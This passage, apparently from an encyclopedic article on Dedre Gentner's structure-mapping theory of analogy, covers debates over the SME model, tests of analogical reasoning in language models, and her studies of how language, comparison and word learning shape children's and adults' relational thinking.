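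Forbus and his co-authors conceded that one of Hofstadter's complaints was fair for some of their examples, namely that a label such as "heat" has no meaning in the program beyond its place in a structure. PHINEAS answers the charge that somebody tailors each input to the desired match, but not the broader charge, because people still wrote the physical theories and vocabulary it uses. Morrison and Dietrich (1995), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, had already called the dispute mistaken because the two camps were explaining different aspects of analogy. That seems right about the theories, but it leaves open how much of SME's success is due to its inputs.

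Automatic encoding has since narrowed that question. Lovett, Forbus and Usher (2010), in *A Structure-Mapping Model of Raven's Progressive Matrices*, reported that their model computed all its own representations, but according to the 2017 paper, a person still had to divide each image into separate objects before the model processed it. Gentner and Forbus wrote in 2025 that for two decades SME has worked mostly on descriptions produced by other systems, which now include deep-learning programs that pick out objects in images and video.

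### Gentner on neural networks

In the 1980s, advocates of neural networks, including Rumelhart, expected them to learn the abilities of symbolic models from experience, without anyone building in symbols. Gentner and the psychologist Arthur Markman published a paper on neural networks and structural alignment in 1993, and Gentner returned to the subject in *Psychology in Cognitive Science* (2010), a history of the field. She judged that some of the most characteristic features of human thinking "have failed to emerge from purely distributed models", meaning networks that spread each piece of knowledge over many numbers. She found that SME and LISA, which both contain explicit structure, had done best at analogy.

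She still considered the movement a success because it had brought learning back to the center of the field and had shown that behavior can look rule-governed without explicit rules. She mainly regretted the decline of research on how minds represent knowledge. She also predicted that some kinds of statistical learning would come to include structural matching from models of analogy.

Forbus and Gentner (2017) later replied, in *Evidence from machines that learn and think like people*, to Brenden Lake and colleagues, who had argued that AI still lacked important ingredients of human thought. Forbus and Gentner agreed that deep learning was brittle and needed vastly more examples than people do. But they disagreed with Lake's group that people predict physical events by running something like a numerical simulation in the head, and held that people rely instead on qualitative knowledge and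 on comparison with earlier cases.

In their December 2025 article, Gentner and Forbus recommend analogical learning to AI researchers, arguing that it needs less data than deep learning, produces models that a person can inspect, and is incremental, while engineers train deep-learning systems offline. The claim about inspection is the strongest, since anyone can read an SME mapping and see why the program drew an inference. The claim about data is harder to assess, because systems built on SME start with a vocabulary of concepts that took people years to write, and counting training examples doesn't include that work.

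Gentner and Forbus call it an open question whether generative AI can carry out analogical processing without a symbolic system attached. The Franklin Institute's profile of Gentner goes further, stating that the machinery of language models bears little resemblance to the human mind and that SME learns "in the same way we do". Gentner and Forbus claim only that structured descriptions are one important kind of representation that people use.

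### Analogy in language models

Holyoak, who disagreed with Gentner about goals, gave the most prominent positive answer to the open question in 2023, when he, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu argued that analogical reasoning had emerged in large language models. Their evidence included letter puzzles like Copycat's. A model could do well on such puzzles if it had seen many of them in training, so Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet or replaced it with symbols, as *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) recounts. People could generally still solve the puzzles, but several GPT models did worse than with the ordinary alphabet. The models also had trouble with grids of digits when the blank was not in the bottom right corner, a change that hardly affected people. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2025 that evidence from altered tasks of this kind supports their view.

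Other tests bear more directly on Gentner's theory because they contrast shared relations with surface similarity. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) cites a benchmark of more than 400 scientific analogies on which GPT-4 and related models often chose answers that broke the one-to-one rule. It also cites a study in which models did about as well as children aged 7 to 12 on four-term analogies, but largely by picking a word associated with the third term. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a similar pattern with stories. Models did well when surface and structural similarities matched, but struggled when the analogy wasn't apparent on the surface. People have a related weakness when they recall cases, but much less when they judge them.

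Most of these results concern GPT-4 and models of its generation. Newer models are far more capable, so the results are poor evidence about what generative AI can do now. Results varied even among the older models: Claude 3 matched people on a task that required turning relations between words into strings of symbols, while two other models did not. Mitchell has nevertheless remained skeptical. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses why AI does not reason as people do and how researchers could measure machine cognition better.

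Test scores alone can't settle whether a model needs a separate symbolic part, so some researchers study models' internal activity. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines small open models on two letter rules, one that moves the last letter forward in the alphabet and one that moves the first letter back. The researchers copy internal activity from a run on one rule into a run on the other and check whether the answer shifts toward the rule the activity came from. This locates components that work with the abstract pattern separately from the particular letters. These components form a circuit already present in the model, and examples in the prompt strengthen it.

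The models largely solved the forward rule after only two examples. On the backward rule, one model, Google's Gemma, got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time after two examples, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related argument that structure arises inside such models without anyone designing it.

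These findings are evidence against the expectation that symbol-like processing requires a separate component. They also weaken the contrast between incremental and offline learning, since a trained model can pick up a new rule from two examples in a prompt, though only after training on an enormous amount of text. But moving a letter along the alphabet is much simpler than aligning two causal systems, as SME does with water and heat, and nobody has yet shown that the same kind of circuit performs such alignments.

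Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches, much as Gentner predicted in 2010. Forbus's group has used language models alongside Companion's symbolic language system to improve its learning from text. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) pairs structural matching with abstractions that a language model draws from stories. This arrangement partly answers the 1992 objection, because a person no longer has to decide what each description should contain.

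## What did Gentner find about language and learning?

Structure-mapping theory explains how people match relations they already have in mind, but not how children acquire those relations. Much of Gentner's research on development addresses that question. In *Mutual Bootstrapping between Language and Analogical Processing*, Gentner and Christie (2010) propose that language and analogy strengthen each other. In their account, people are born able to align two cases, and comparing cases reveals the relations they share. Words for those relations then help people keep them in mind and reuse them.

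### Nouns before verbs

Gentner's work on language and learning started with children's first words, most of which are nouns. Gentner (1982) argued in *Why Nouns Are Learned before Verbs* that objects are easier to pick out than relations. A dog moves as one piece and stands out from the lawn behind it, so a baby has probably noticed it as a thing before hearing the word "dog" and only has to attach the word to it. Gentner called this the natural partitions hypothesis.

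A scene shows the meaning of a verb less clearly. When a bottle drifts into a cave, an English speaker usually puts the manner of movement in the verb and says that it floated in. A Spanish speaker puts the path in the verb and says, roughly, that it entered floating. Children therefore have to learn which parts of an event their language's verbs describe. In Gentner's account, the hard part is "packaging and lexicalizing" relations, or bundling them into word meanings, rather than noticing movement or direction.

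Gentner (2006), in *Why Verbs Are Hard to Learn*, cites an experiment in which adults watched silent videos of mothers talking to small children, with a beep wherever the mother had said a particular word. The adults correctly guessed about three times as many nouns as verbs. Since they already knew the words, immaturity cannot be the whole reason that children find verbs hard. Children take even longer to learn verbs with complicated meanings. In Gentner's 1975 study of possession verbs, three-year-olds correctly acted out "give" and "take", but children did not manage "buy" and "sell" until they were about eight.

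Children also learn verbs more slowly than nouns even when they hear both equally often. Gentner (2016), in *Language as Cognitive Tool Kit*, describes a study in which two-and-a-half-year-olds heard three new nouns or three new verbs equally often over several sessions. By the end, they could say an average of 1.18 of the nouns and 0.63 of the verbs.

### Mandarin, Navajo and Tzeltal

English might cause the pattern. A child learning English hears "jump", "jumps", "jumped" and "jumping" but only "dog" and "dogs", which makes the verb harder to recognize. Gentner suggested in 1982 that verbs might be easier to learn in Mandarin, which puts no such endings on nouns or verbs. She had data on only two Mandarin-speaking children, and nouns made up about 60% of each child's words.

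Twila Tardif, a developmental psychologist, got the opposite result in 1996. Nine of the ten Mandarin-speaking 22-month-olds she recorded used more different verbs than nouns, and the tenth used neither. Tardif told Scientific American that when a baby points, her instinct is to name the object, while her Mandarin-speaking babysitter named the action the child seemed to want. Mandarin speakers also tend to use general nouns such as "vehicle" with precise verbs for driving, riding or pushing, while English speakers name the car or the bus and say that it "goes".

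Tardif, Gelman and Xu (1999), in *Putting the "Noun Bias" in Context*, then compared 24 toddlers in Beijing with 24 in an American university town, all about 20 months old. The researchers recorded each child looking at a picture book, playing with mechanical toys and playing with ordinary toys, and the mothers filled in a vocabulary checklist. On every measure, the Beijing children had relatively more verbs and fewer nouns than the American children. In both languages, nouns dominated the children's speech during book reading but not during play.

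Gentner replied that an hour of talk is a poor sample of what a child knows. Tardif's 1996 recordings showed vocabularies of fewer than 80 words, while the later checklist showed more than 300, with twice as many nouns as verbs. This is a good reason to doubt that Mandarin-speaking children know more verbs than nouns, but checklists are biased toward nouns. Tardif and colleagues cite research on English in which the share of nouns was higher on checklists than in children's combined vocabularies, and the share in recordings was closer to the combined figure.

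Gentner also looked for languages in which children should be most likely to learn verbs early. With Lera Boroditsky, a cognitive scientist, she chose Navajo, whose verbs carry much of a sentence's meaning. Gentner and Boroditsky restate the 1982 argument in *Early Acquisition of Nouns and Verbs* (2008) and add that relations depend on the things they connect, so children are likely to represent the things first. In her 2006 chapter, Gentner counts Navajo among the languages in which nouns outnumber verbs in early vocabularies.

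That chapter gives fuller results for Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico with unusually specific verbs, including one for eating meat and another for eating soft things such as bananas. Gentner and the linguist Penelope Brown worked with local women to draw up a checklist of 594 words, then read it to the caretakers of five children. All five reportedly said more nouns than verbs, averaging about 175 nouns and 133 verbs.

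However, the checklist contained 283 nouns and only 207 verbs. The children said about 62% of the listed nouns and 64% of the listed verbs, so the noun advantage largely reflects the greater number of nouns on the list. Gentner and Brown had tried to include every verb a child might know and counted different forms of one verb separately, which should have favored verbs. A separate record of one Tzeltal girl's first 52 words also had more nouns than verbs, 31 to 20. Still, 20 verbs is many for that stage, since most studies of other languages find ten or fewer.

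Gentner accepts that language and culture affect the size of the noun advantage. The evidence supports a noun advantage in most of the languages studied, but it depends too much on how researchers count to establish a universal law.

### A shared name as a reason to compare

Gentner sees the delay in learning verbs as part of a wider pattern: beginners in any subject notice objects before relations. Young children match a round red ball with a round red apple before they match a rolling ball with a rolling toy car. To start matching by relations, they need comparisons that bring relations out, but on their own they mostly compare things that look alike.

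In an experiment published in 2011, Gentner, Florencia Anggoro and Raquel Klibanoff tested whether words could help children see how things are related. They showed children a knife with a melon and asked what went with paper "in the same way". The right answer was scissors, which cut paper as a knife cuts a melon. Six-year-olds chose the scissors, but younger children tended to choose a pencil or more paper. Four-and-a-half-year-olds succeeded if they also saw an axe paired with a tree. They did better still when the experimenter called the knife the "fep" for the melon and the axe the "fep" for the tree.

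The children had never heard the word "fep", so it could not have conveyed the idea of cutting. Gentner argues that children learn early to expect things with the same name to be alike in some way, so they compare things that share a name. Once they find the relation, the name also helps them remember it and apply it elsewhere.

Psychologists disagree about why children get better at analogy. Gentner, Rattermann and colleagues argued in *Two Forces in the Development of Relational Similarity* (1995) that children improve mainly because they know more, and that learning words for relations is crucial. Lindsey Richland and colleagues replied in 2006 that children also need enough self-control to resist matching objects just because the objects are similar.

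Gentner, Simms and Flusberg (2009), in *Relational Language Helps Children Reason Analogically*, asked children to match two pictures by their relations when an object in one picture resembled the wrong object in the other. Children aged three and a half, five and seven all did better when they heard relational language. In a second experiment, children who heard it did as well as children who had no misleading object to ignore. Poor self-control alone does not easily explain that improvement, though the words may have helped by directing attention, which would leave a role for maturing self-control.

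### Spatial words and hidden cards

In one study, children who used more spatial words between 14 and 46 months did better on spatial puzzles at 54 months. A talent for spatial thinking might explain both, so Jeffrey Loewenstein and Gentner ran an experiment in 2005 in which they controlled what children heard.

They showed three-and-a-half- and four-year-olds two identical three-level boxes with a card on each level. One card in each box had a star on its back. The experimenter placed the starred card in the first box as the child watched, and the child then looked for the starred card "in the same place" in the second box. Each child had six tries and saw the right answer after each. A child who guessed would find the card a third of the time.

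Before this game, the experimenter had asked half the children to put toy animals "on", "in" or "under" a box. The others heard only general phrases such as "Can you put this one right here?" The experimenter used no spatial words during the game itself, yet the first group did significantly better. They still did better two days later, when the experimenter simply asked both groups to play again. Older children succeeded without hearing the words first, presumably because the distinctions had become habitual.

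Loewenstein and Gentner then made the game harder by putting matching objects in the wrong places. "Top", "middle" and "bottom" now helped more than "on", "in" and "under". The first three words form an ordered series and the others don't, so the result agrees with the systematicity principle. The difference also makes it unlikely that any spatial talk would have helped equally, for instance by making the children more alert.

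In 2013, Gentner, Susan Goldin-Meadow and two colleagues used the same game to study deaf children in Istanbul who had no conventional language. The children could not learn speech, and their hearing parents had not exposed them to sign language. Such children invent their own gestures, called homesigns. The researchers first observed one group and found no consistent gestures for spatial relations. They then compared a second group, aged about six, on the game with hearing Turkish children who had performed equally well on another spatial task. The hearing children did far better, and the deaf children barely exceeded chance.

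Gentner concludes that the deaf children lacked a stable set of spatial relations with which to align the two boxes. The matching rules out a general weakness in spatial tasks as a simple explanation. But children without a shared language miss a lot besides words for places, including most explanations and much ordinary conversation, and the study can't separate the effects of these losses. The 2005 experiment is therefore stronger evidence that spatial words in particular make a difference, while the 2013 study suggests how large the effect of going without language may be.

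### Infants

Babies could not think about relations if doing so depended entirely on language. In 2018, Erin Anderson, Gentner, Sue Hespos and a colleague tested three-month-olds on the relations "same" and "different". They showed some infants pairs of identical toys and others pairs of different toys until the infants lost interest. They then showed all the infants both kinds of pair, made up of new toys. An infant who looked longer at the pairs with the unfamiliar relation had learned something more general than the appearance of particular toys.

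The three-month-olds showed signs of having learned the relation after seeing just two pairs alternately, but not after seeing six different pairs. They evidently gained more from comparing the same two pairs repeatedly than from seeing more varied examples. Drawing their attention to individual toys beforehand disrupted the learning, much as salient objects distract older children. The ability is fragile at that age, but it is present long before children understand words for relations.

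In 2022, Anderson and colleagues found no effect of language on how well infants learned relations. Before a similar task, 12-month-olds saw pairs of objects while an experimenter called them "same" or "different". These infants learned the relations no better than infants in a 2015 study who had heard no labels. Naming the individual objects did not hinder learning either, although it does in older children.

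This separates the two parts of Gentner's claim, because comparison can reveal a relation without help from language, but a word for the relation does not help automatically. The word's benefit seems to appear only after infancy, possibly because a one-year-old who hears "same" doesn't know that it refers to a pair instead of a thing. The null result comes from comparing two separate studies, however, so it can't rule out a small benefit. Gentner had earlier described research in which hearing a repeated word seemed to help seven- to nine-month-olds notice that a cartoon figure kept taking the same path. But when different women performed the same action, a new verb made the action harder for infants to recognize.

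Preschoolers fail some relational tasks that resemble ones infants pass. In 2016 Christian Hoyos, Ruxue Shao and Gentner suggested that learning words may temporarily cause this difficulty. Children of that age are learning many nouns, which may draw their attention to objects and away from relations.

### Recall in adults

Adults tend to recall earlier cases by surface similarity, so teachers often have students compare two examples of a principle, hoping the students will recognize it in the future. In 2009 Gentner, Loewenstein, Forbus and Leigh Thompson, who studies negotiation, asked whether comparing examples could also help people recall cases they had stored in memory long before.

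The cases concerned a negotiating technique called a contingent contract. Two sides who disagree about the future, for example about how well a product will sell, let the terms depend on what happens. Participants who compared two such cases were better at recalling a matching case than those who did not compare them. The researchers found this in three experiments on people's memories of their own lives and in two more with cases that participants had read for the study.

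Gentner and colleagues argue that comparing cases strips away their particulars. Someone who has read only about a dispute over sales tends to remember other stories about sales, while someone who has compared two different disputes can search memory with a more abstract pattern. The experiments with supplied cases matter because nobody can check how well a remembered event from someone's own life matches, or how many such events the person had to draw on. In 2020, Anja Jamrozik and Gentner extended the argument to language, finding that labels for relations also help adults recall cases they would otherwise miss.

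### The career of metaphor

Comparison can also give a word a new meaning. In "The Career of Metaphor" (2005), Brian Bowdle and Gentner argued that people understand a new metaphor by comparison and a familiar one by categorization. Someone who hears for the first time that a gene is a blueprint has to compare genes with architects' drawings and work out that both guide how something is built. After many such uses, "blueprint" gains a second meaning, anything that serves as a plan, and listeners can place genes directly in that category.

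Bowdle and Gentner tested this through grammar, since "is like" suggests a comparison and "is" suggests membership in a category. People preferred "is like" for new figures of speech and were more willing to accept "is" for familiar ones. The researchers also produced part of this change in the laboratory, where people became more willing to use a base with "is" after reading several new comparisons that used it.

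Sam Glucksberg and Catrinel Haught objected in 2006 that some new metaphors work as categories from the start. People readily accept "my lawyer was a well-paid shark", although they have probably never heard the phrase. On this view, a metaphor's aptness matters more than its familiarity. The example is not decisive, because "shark" already had its second meaning and only "well-paid" was new. Lara Jones and Zachary Estes published stronger evidence the same year. They varied aptness and familiarity separately and found that aptness better predicted whether people treated a metaphor as a category. Bowdle and Gentner's account still explains how words like "blueprint" gain a second meaning, but familiarity is probably not the only thing that determines how people understand a metaphor.

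### Children's explanations

Gentner has also studied whether comparison helps children explain how things work. At the Chicago Children's Museum, where families build model skyscrapers, Gentner and colleagues had children compare two model buildings, only one of which had a diagonal brace. They reported in 2016 that a single brief comparison could teach children that a brace makes a structure more stable. The museum setting suggests that the effect does not depend on a quiet laboratory. In 2017, Hoyos and Gentner reported that such comparisons also help children come up with explanations themselves.

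In 2025, Zheng and Gentner reported to the Cognitive Science Society that comparison helps children form explanations that apply beyond a single example. This is the most recent study of its kind in *Publications*, Northwestern University's list of Gentner's papers.
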